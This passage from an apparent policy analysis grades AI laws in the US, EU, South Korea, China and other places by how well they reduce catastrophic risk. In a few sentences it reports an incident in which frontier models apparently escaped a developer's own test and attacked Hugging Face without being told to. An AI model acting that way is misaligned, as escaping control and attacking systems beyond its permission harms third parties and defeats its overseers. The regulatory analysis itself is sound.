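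Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These laws restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, and they also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5. A company with millions of users cannot easily check their citizenship. Anthropic pulled its two strongest models from the market on 12 June and restored them on 1 July.

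OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". GPT-5.6 Sol became widely available on 9 July.

Within a month of an order that disclaimed licensing, the government had decided when the public could use two companies' leading models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. Two think tanks on opposite sides of politics had reached that view sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary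 approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and adds that the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. Developers therefore have to pass a test whose contents and pass mark are not public.

President Biden had earlier used general powers in this way. His 2023 order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. Loesel (2026) notes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office.

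### Can export law do the work of a safety law?

The strongest constraint that any government has yet placed on a frontier model came from American export law, which does not mention AI. It led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, which no AI statute in force in June 2026 gave American officials the power to order. Europeans also lost access, because they are foreigners under export law. This happened seven weeks before the European Commission could have ordered a withdrawal itself.

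The main argument for relying on export controls is that they work quickly. If a model were found to be able to design a weapon a week after its release, no other American power could take it off the market as fast. The Commerce Department did not have to show that anyone had been harmed, wait for an audit or prove that a company had departed from its framework. It did not need a compute threshold or a revenue limit. Wilful violations of export law can bring prison terms of up to 20 years, which an executive is likely to take more seriously than a $1 million fine for the company.

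But the order's legal basis is weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog disputes the theory that letting foreigners use a model exports the technology it might describe to them. It argues that the model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that the Commerce Department's own export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could instead have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but the entry that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Anthropic's compliance did not settle whether the order was lawful.

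Export law is also a poor fit for catastrophic risk because it applies when technology reaches foreigners, and an American extremist could do the same harm with the same model. A company that let only American staff use a model, inside its own offices, would not be exporting it, however dangerous it was. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the government's vetting shortly before it took part in the July breach, but vetting who may use a released model could not have prevented an escape from its developer's own test. An export order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

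The absence of published criteria also makes it hard for the government to rebut suspicions about its motives, whether or not they are right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and suggests that the administration acted partly out of hostility to Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. Axios similarly describes a policy of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Developers cannot prepare for a standard they have not seen, and those that fear a hostile order have a reason to tell the government less about what their models can do. RANE adds that the controls could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

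According to Transformer, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objects to how this was done. That view seems right. Export controls are worth keeping as an emergency measure, but they don't require officials to act, so officials who use them against one model can ignore the next. A safety statute with a power to stop releases would need published criteria, a right to be heard and coverage of internal use. The EU's powers meet the first two conditions better than American practice does, and might meet the third.

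### Grades

A power to stop a model has a direct pathway, because a company that obeyed the order would prevent or limit the harm. The low scores are based on an indirect pathway, because no law requires the Commission to use the power. Export controls are included only for comparison and are not ranked with the AI clauses.

| Power | Pathway | Coverage | Demand | Checkability | Sanction | Score as written (range) | Score today |
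|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information, EU (Article 91) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.31 (0.26–0.69) | 0.31 |
| Test a model, EU (Article 92) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 (0.31–0.76) | 0.69 |
| Require change or withdrawal, EU (Article 93) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.90 (0.41–1.00) | 0.90 |
| Newsom's order, California | – | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary framework, US federal | – | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
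| Export controls, US federal (not an AI law) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 (0–0.90) | 0.82 |

Information requests are rated as an indirect pathway because companies write the replies themselves, and the Commission has been reading and supplementing those replies since the autumn. A test could show officials the danger directly. Testing scores low because the 36 people in the unit might not notice what a model hides.

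The EU's power to require withdrawal has the highest central score of any clause so far, but nobody has used it. Its score shouldn't be added to those of the EU's other duties, because it already contributes to their sanction grade. Fines have no row of their own for the same reason. They count toward the sanction grade of every other clause, which is 3 for the EU and 2 for the states. If California raised its fines to the EU's level, the score of its framework clause would rise only from 0.56 to 0.62, because the state would still depend on insiders to learn of a breach. New York deleted a ban on unreasonably risky releases that would have scored about 0.69, compared with 0.56 for the framework duty it kept.

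The range for export controls starts at 0 because a court might hold that they do not apply to the use of a model. The voluntary framework scores 0 because its text requires nothing. Companies still had reason to cooperate in June, since the Commerce Department had just shown how it could act against a company that displeased it.

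## What do national laws in Asia add?

South Korea, China, Japan and Vietnam all have AI laws in force. Only South Korea's act imposes a safety duty on developers based on how much compute they used to train a model. The South Korean government has promised not to investigate or fine companies during the act's first year, except in serious cases. China controls what reaches the public more tightly than any other country covered here, but it checks mainly for forbidden content, not dangerous abilities.

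### South Korea's duty for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of its largest AI systems, and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents (translated in Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). The company must send the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides what methods it must use.

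The enforcement decree, a set of detailed rules issued under the act, limits Article 32 to AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 operations;
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have a broad and significant effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

South Korea's compute threshold is almost the same as the one in the American state laws, but South Korea has no revenue limit, so a start-up with few sales that reached the threshold would have the same duties as Google. The article also covers AI systems of every kind, including specialised models for designing proteins, which the state laws and the EU's duties on general-purpose models leave out. However, the known protein-design models use far less compute than the threshold.

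The company is the first to judge whether a model meets the other conditions. A developer could argue that last year's flagship model no longer uses state-of-the-art technology, even though criminals could still misuse it. The act also defines a developer as somebody who develops *and provides* AI, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Once the company releases the model, the duty to manage risks over its whole life should also cover the period of internal use, but any harm from that use may already have happened.

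According to Park, Article 32 draws partly on California's vetoed SB 1047 but omits the bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and its shutdown duty. Article 32 goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because the government automatically receives the results of a company's risk work on each covered system.

South Korean officials called the country's safety duty for frontier AI a world first (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). It was the first among countries, but the EU and California already had such duties in force.

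Article 32 does not define a safety accident or set a deadline for reporting one. The ministry planned to settle such details in a notice, and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft with filing deadlines ranging from seven days to a year. An event like the July breach of Hugging Face looks like a safety accident in the ordinary sense, and Article 32, unlike California's definition, does not require an injury or deception. Whether a developer would have to report such an event promptly depends on the notice.

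### Reach over foreign companies

When Park wrote in spring 2026, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations, and probably only a few American models had, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on foreign companies. Article 4 of the act extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

A foreign company with no address in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

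| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (about $690 million) |
| Revenue from AI in the previous year | 10 billion won (about $7 million) |
| Average daily Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year | 1 million |
| Earlier fine under the act | Any |

The dollar figures assume 1,450 won to the dollar. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) says the representative's tasks include submitting the safety results for large models. The ministry therefore has someone in Seoul to contact, while California has no such contact for a developer based in Beijing. A small foreign laboratory that posts a powerful model online may meet none of the conditions for having to appoint a representative, and South Korea would then have little practical power over it.

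The penalties are very small relative to a large developer's revenue. Shin & Kim list fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for failing to appoint a representative or to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, but no fine for breaking Article 32 itself. Under Article 40 of the act, the ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can then be fined up to 30 million won.

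An order from the ministry could still matter to a company that wants government customers in South Korea or does not want to explain to users elsewhere why it defied a safety regulator. But these pressures are commercial, and they would be weakest for a developer with little business in South Korea.

### The grace period

The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. According to Shin & Kim, it will investigate before then only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations. This exception does little to prevent a catastrophe, because it applies mainly after people have been hurt. During the grace period, the ministry would probably not investigate a company that never assessed its model for bioweapons risk unless the model contributed to a death.

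The grace period is due to end in January 2027 but may be extended. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it, as 김 (2026) reports in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*. It argued that the government should clarify the act's vague parts before fining anyone. It complained about the labelling rules and the duties on "high-impact" systems, which affect far more Korean companies than Article 32 does. Companies' questions to the ministry show a similar pattern. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries about the act, and 212 of them concerned transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

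The employers have a reasonable argument about labelling, since a start-up could build a system to a provisional standard and then have to rebuild it. That argument hardly applies to frontier developers, which already write risk assessments for California and the EU. The government could extend the grace period for small companies and end it for Article 32.

No investigation or order against a frontier developer under Article 32 has become public. South Korea has signed voluntary agreements with two of the companies the article was written for. On 17 June 2026, its AI Safety Institute agreed with OpenAI to cooperate on the safety of advanced AI (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). A day later, the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers misuse risks in Korean and adversarial testing of autonomous agents (박, 2026, *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*). Officials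 may learn more about the models through these agreements than from a company's written results, but the act does not require companies to make them.

### Power, water and nuclear plants

The act also regulates high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the act's opening articles, lists energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities among these areas. An AI failure in any of them could injure many people. Companies must have a risk management plan for these systems, assign people to oversee them and keep records of their safety measures.

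The ministry has interpreted these duties narrowly. Its guideline covers electricity and water supply only when AI runs them fully automatically. The decree exempts nuclear power facilities from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. According to Park, the ministry believes few current uses qualify, apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver in at least some conditions.

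It is also unclear whether the duties apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that someone else connects to a power grid. The presidential council on AI strategy, of which Park is a member, has asked the ministry to explicitly exclude general-purpose models. That would be fair to developers who cannot see how customers use their models, but the clause would then have almost no bearing on frontier companies.

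### Proposals to strengthen the act

Members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the act has general rules on high-impact AI but no separate safety regime for high-risk models. That overlooks Article 32, but they are right that the article does not let the state designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold, a power the European Commission has.

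Another bill would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues filed it on 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face announced its breach. In September, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) still listed agents among the new risks that the law had yet to address. The amendments that took effect on 21 July mainly concern public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable groups, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

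### China's check before release

China has no general AI law. Park lists four sets of rules for particular uses: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and labels on synthetic content. A group of scholars proposed a general law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot, and the authorities expect companies to finish the process before launch. Officials can inspect a service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service for serious violations. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

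China routinely requires companies to satisfy an official before the public can use their generative AI services, and this has applied to the companies behind its leading chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024. No American state has a comparable check, and OpenAI and Anthropic first faced something similar in the United States in June 2026.

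China's security assessment was not designed for catastrophic risk. Article 4 of the measures bans content that incites subversion of the state, harms national unity, promotes terrorism or extremism, or spreads obscenity or false information. A national standard on the security of generative AI services, which companies use to prepare for the assessment, lists 31 risks, most of which concern banned political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. A model could refuse every question on the banned topics and pass the assessment, yet still give a competent chemist useful help with a nerve agent.

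The check might reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect. A filter for terrorist content would probably catch some requests for help with weapons, and an official worried about a model could keep it from the public. But an assessor looking for political content has no particular reason to measure how well a model writes code for cyberattacks.

The measures also do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore lose control of a model during internal testing without breaking the measures. They arguably do not cover companies that post model weights for foreigners to download either, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

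The other Chinese clauses add little. The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require labels on synthetic text, images, sound and video, but labels do not make a dangerous model safer. The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no duty on developers, though regulators could later cite it as a basis for binding rules on frontier models.

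The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee and the state's cyber emergency centre published in September 2025, discusses AI escaping human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The framework is voluntary, but officials can give standards force by using them to decide whether to accept a filing, as they do with the standard on generative AI. If the assessment began to include tests for dangerous abilities, China could have one of the world's strongest clauses without passing a new statute.

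### Japan and Vietnam

Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no enforceable duty about large-scale harm. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance and international norms instead of regulation and penalties. Officials can study cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but a company that rejects the advice faces no fine under the act. Publicity might still persuade a company that cares about its reputation in Japan to follow the advice.

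Vietnam's AI law sorts AI systems by risk, puts its strictest duties on systems that could seriously harm life, health or national security, and requires companies to deal with and report serious incidents. These duties could apply to a catastrophe. But they depend on how a company classifies a system, not on what the underlying model can do, so a developer that offers only a general chatbot might never trigger the strictest ones. There is no public record of the law being used against a frontier developer.

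### Grades

South Korea's safety duty has a direct pathway because a company that really assessed and mitigated its risks would make a catastrophe less likely. The duty's sanction grade is 1, despite the fixed fine, because the fine costs a large developer almost nothing and applies only after the company has ignored an order.

| Clause | Pathway | Coverage | Demand | Checkability | Sanction | Score as written (range) | Score today |
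|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty for the largest models, South Korea | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 (0.24–0.74) | 0 |
| High-impact systems, South Korea | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 (0–0.47) | 0 |
| Security assessment and filing, China | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 (0–0.45) | 0.38 |
| High-risk systems and serious incidents, Vietnam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 (0–0.28) | 0.17 |

South Korea's safety duty gets the same central score as California's framework clause. California's fines are almost 50 times larger, but the Korean ministry can demand information more easily. Fines scaled to turnover would raise the Korean score to 0.74. The high score depends on the ministry's notice setting demanding methods and on counting the small fine as an ordinary fixed one. The Korean score is currently 0 because the ministry is holding back its sanctions.

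China's range starts at 0 because one could reasonably conclude that checking for political content has no effect on catastrophic risk. Its coverage grade is 1 because the leading American companies do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. Its grades for demand, checkability and sanction are high because China enforces its content rules firmly, so the halving for an indirect pathway matters more here than for any other clause.

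Vietnam's law gets the lowest score for a clause with any pathway, because its terms are general and leave much for the officials who will apply them to decide. Japan's act, China's labelling rules and the AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law all score 0.

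## Do child-safety, deepfake, discrimination and disclosure laws matter for catastrophic risk?

Most enacted AI clauses protect individuals, such as a child who confides in a chatbot, a woman whose face someone has pasted into pornography, or a job applicant rejected by software. These harms are common and can ruin or end lives. A clause that prevents them very well can still score 0 here, because the score measures only its effect on disasters that kill dozens of people or cost billions of dollars.

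### Companion chatbots and children

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The company must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

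SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is much more demanding. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must describe its testing methods, explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks, and take measures that "reasonably mitigate any child safety risk" it finds. Companies with revenue of $500 million or more need an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. If the assessment of an update shows a greater risk to children, these companies must complete the audit before releasing the update.

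No American frontier law requires an outside check before release, or precautions that a court can judge for reasonableness. In 2025 both SB 243 and SB 53 lost their audit clauses. Self-reporting replaced the audits in SB 243, and some supporters then dropped their support, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A year later legislators brought audits back for chatbots that children use but not for frontier models, which partly explains the difference between the two kinds of law.

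The fines differ even more. SB 1119 allows fines of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million, 50 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

Neither chatbot law would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to injure other people, and an attack on a school could injure more than 50. But encouragement is not one of the three kinds of model behaviour in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 1119 does not require a company to find out whether its chatbot can help somebody make a pathogen. The act would probably still apply to most frontier developers, because its definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.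 A general assistant that remembers its users and talks about their lives may well be covered.

### Intimate deepfakes

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies to the people who post the images and the sites that host them, and does not limit what a model can do.

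The EU's new bans apply to AI systems themselves. According to the law firm Cooley, from 2 December 2026 companies may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The bans also cover systems with other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of their design and they lack adequate safeguards. The developer of a general image generator could therefore break the rule without wanting anyone to make such images. Systems already on the market are also covered.

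These bans do not address weapons or loss of control, but their wording would work for both. For example, the EU could ban any model that foreseeably and reproducibly gives working instructions for a nerve agent and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban would not depend on the developer's own framework or a compute threshold, and an official could check compliance by testing the model. With grades of 2 for pathway and coverage and 3 for everything else, it would score 0.90, the same as the Commission's power to withdraw a model. New York deleted a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which had a similar purpose but a vaguer test.

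### Labels, automated decisions and training data

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, to label deepfakes, and to mark synthetic media in a machine-readable form. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of heavily used generative models to offer a free detection tool and to embed provenance data, which records where content came from, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed bills that strengthen the act and prohibit deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

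Telling users that a chatbot is a machine does not make a weapon harder to build. Marking images and video is slightly more relevant to catastrophic risk, because the marks could help expose large-scale deception.

Laws on automated decisions are mostly meant to keep software from treating people unfairly. These include Colorado's rewritten act and California's SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The Texas law bars developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Putting a human manager in charge of dismissals does not reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic, which has different causes.

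The EU's high-risk rules are a partial exception because they cover critical infrastructure as well as hiring and credit. A company that supplies AI for running a power grid will have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack. If a model began to shut down substations, an operator who could see this and override it might prevent deaths. These duties do not start until 2 December 2027, and Cooley notes that high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Some publicly run utilities might try to use the later date.

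The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California's AB 2013 has required something similar from developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026. Legislators wrote these clauses mainly with copyright and privacy in mind. In principle, it would help outsiders to know whether a developer had removed papers on enhancing viruses from its training data. But a developer can meet a general duty of this kind by listing "scientific articles", which doesn't show whether it removed those papers.

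### Could these laws help indirectly?

A supporter could argue that the laws still make a catastrophe less likely indirectly, because regulators gain staff and legal experience, courts work out how careful a developer has to be, companies build testing and monitoring systems they can reuse, and provenance marks make large influence campaigns easier to spot.

The argument about regulators is most convincing in the EU, where the AI Office handles both kinds of rule. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's new powers over AI systems to those of competition regulators. It can inspect companies, accept binding commitments, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, that is about $6.8 million a day. An inspection that began with an unlabelled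 chatbot might show officials how the company monitors its models, which would help in a later inquiry into a model's escape. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in August, and complaints about labels could take time the office needs for dangerous capabilities.

California offers weaker support. The April 2026 version of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to adopt regulations and publish a yearly report on the audits. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected significant one-time costs for the regulations and major annual costs for the report, much of which would presumably have paid for staff. The final act requires neither, and lets the attorney general obtain an audit report only for cause. Companies will report on their suicide protocols to the Office of Suicide Prevention, while frontier developers report incidents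 to the Office of Emergency Services, so officials who learn from one set of reports may never see the other.

Lawsuits under SB 243 or SB 1119 will mostly be about whether a company did what the statute lists, such as maintaining a protocol or limiting a child's session to an hour. A judge can decide that without ruling on how much care a developer owes the public in general. The child in such a case is the company's customer, whereas the victims of a bioweapon would be strangers harmed by a criminal who used the company's product, and courts are usually slower to hold a company liable for somebody else's crime.

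California's AB 316 bears more directly on catastrophic risk. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the July breach, OpenAI could not escape liability by pointing out that nobody had told its models to attack. Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence or some other legal wrong. The law applies whatever the model's size and whether or not the developer has released it, so it covers cases that SB 53's definitions miss. Its main weakness is that a lawsuit needs a surviving company able to pay, and damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns.

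The statutes give some support to the argument about reusable testing. SB 1119 requires companies to assess a finished product's safety before releasing it, and a release process that already has one mandatory check can accommodate another. The Texas law rewards testing by giving a company a defence against liability if it finds its own violation through adversarial testing. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that tests more thoroughly may only find more incidents to report.

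But child-safety tests do not carry over to catastrophic risk. SB 1119 lets a company reuse an assessment made for another law only if that assessment has "a substantially similar scope and effect", and a study of whether a chatbot flatters children has almost nothing in common with a study of whether it can design a toxin. The companies most likely to train dangerous models also had staff, classifiers and release procedures for catastrophic risks before any of these laws existed. A newcomer without such a system would benefit more from the laws, but newcomers with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the child-safety audits until 2032.

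The auditing requirements in these laws seem most likely to be reused for catastrophic risk. The audits that SB 1119 requires appear to fall under AB 1405, which restricts AI audits in California to registered auditors from 2029. Large companies will therefore have to pay for these auditors, who until now could expect regular work only from Illinois's audits of frontier developers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Virginia already have auditing frameworks. If California later decided to audit frontier developers, it could draw on auditors who already knew some of the companies' internal controls, though they would still need to hire specialists in biology and cybersecurity.

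Provenance marks could matter if somebody circulated a forged video of a president ordering a missile strike. They would help only if the forger used a generator that adds them, the mark survived editing, a platform read and displayed it, and officials or viewers noticed in time. California's new ban on deleting watermarks addresses the mark's survival, and its rules for large platforms address reading and display. But a hostile intelligence service can run an open-weight model that adds no marks, and California's ban on removing them would not deter it. The marks would be more useful against careless or commercial deception. Reliable marks on genuine footage might do more, because a camera's signature would give officials a reason to trust an authentic video. California will require camera makers to offer this option.

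Despite these benefits, such laws also take up attention in legislatures and companies. According to WilmerHale, California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August 2026, the last day of its session. None of them appears to have included the wider incident-reporting clause that OpenAI had requested ten days earlier. This is consistent with smaller issues crowding out catastrophic risk, but proposals made so late in a session usually fail anyway.

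Other evidence suggests that legislators can do both. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart in 2025, and signed SB 1119 within a day of the two auditing bills in 2026. Public anger about chatbots may also make legislators more willing to regulate the same companies on other matters.

The cost inside companies is easier to see in the text of the laws. A legal department that compares a possible $50 million fine for a children's chatbot with a $1 million fine for breaching the frontier act will spend its money on compliance for the chatbot. Broad rules on ordinary uses also create work for companies that pose no catastrophic risk. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 947 has "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" that would make compliance difficult. These costs are small compared with the largest developers' revenue, but safety specialists are scarce, and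 extra spending cannot quickly increase their number.

The indirect benefits seem real but small, and they depend on later decisions by legislators, companies and courts. The auditing market and AB 316 are the best examples, but neither justifies treating child-safety, deepfake or disclosure laws in general as protection against catastrophe.

### The Texas ban on AI that incites violence

A few clauses outside the frontier laws are more relevant to mass harm. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA, or HB 149), in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to commit suicide, harm someone else or engage in crime (Texas Legislature, *Business and Commerce Code*, 2025).

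The ban would cover a company that tuned a model to recruit bombers for a terrorist group, and could prevent some attacks if the company obeyed it. But no frontier developer is known to want this, and a civil fine is unlikely to deter a group that plans mass murder. The more realistic danger is a general model that helps an attacker without its developer intending it to. The act does not cover that case, and it expressly protects a developer when another person uses its system in a prohibited way.

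Enforcement is also slow. The attorney general may demand information after a complaint, but may not go to court until 60 days after notifying the company. If the company fixes the problem in that time, the attorney general cannot sue. Because the waiting period covers every kind of action, it seems to rule out even an urgent court order against a system that is urging people to kill. The fine for a violation that a company cannot cure is between $80,000 and $200,000, and the attorney general cannot collect a fine for a system that nobody has deployed.

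### Montana's rule for critical infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act took effect when the governor signed it in April 2025. Under its infrastructure clause, reproduced in the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company that uses AI to control all or part of a critical facility "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". A dam operator could therefore let an AI system control the floodgates before developing a policy for managing the risks.

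The original bill was much stronger because, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, it required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". That duty bore directly on catastrophic risk, since an operator who could take back control of floodgates, for example, could limit the damage whatever had gone wrong with the model. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, though Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns.

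The rest of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) weakens the clause further. The act contains no penalty and no deadline for the policy. It counts an AI system as critical only if the system plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. It also excludes most chatbots, as long as an acceptable-use policy prohibits them from generating unlawful content.

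Montana's act mainly protects computing from government restriction. Any state restriction on the lawful private use of computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. A later statute could override this, but a state agency or city trying to limit dangerous training runs would have to meet the test. The act may therefore make catastrophic risk slightly harder to address in Montana, though public protection qualifies as a compelling interest under it.

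### Human control of nuclear weapons

Congress made it US policy in Section 1638 of its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The policy includes the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, helped draft the section and describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization remains under human control.

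The section contains no prohibition, reporting duty or penalty, so its effect depends on whether military officials choose to follow it. Many probably will, since armed forces take declared policy seriously. But the section does not rule out AI in early-warning systems. If such a system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and the president ordered a launch in response, that order would still be a positive human action.

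The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) did little to fill the gap. FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the act's nuclear provisions, mentions none on AI. LawAI lists several AI provisions elsewhere in the act, including ones for a committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models, and security requirements for AI systems that the Pentagon buys. The security requirements might lead the Pentagon's AI suppliers to protect their models better.

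Congress may adopt a firmer rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require military AI to have fail-safes for manual control, and set up a repository of system failures and near misses. The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. As of mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate version had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

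### A law on synthetic DNA

AB 1864 may be the most promising part of California's 2026 package, although it does not regulate AI. It requires gene synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, to follow safety guidelines, verify their customers and screen the genetic material they send out. A would-be terrorist with instructions from a model still needs the physical ingredients, so screening could stop him whichever model he used, including an open-weight one that nobody can recall. He might still order from a supplier abroad that does not screen.

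### Grades

The method scores a clause 0 if it doesn't bind any frontier developer. This is a limitation for infrastructure, nuclear weapons and DNA, where the most useful duty may fall on someone else. AB 1864 is not in the table because it is not an AI law.

| Clause | Pathway | Coverage | Demand | Checkability | Sanction | Score as written (range) | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
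| Chatbot notices and suicide protocols (SB 243) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
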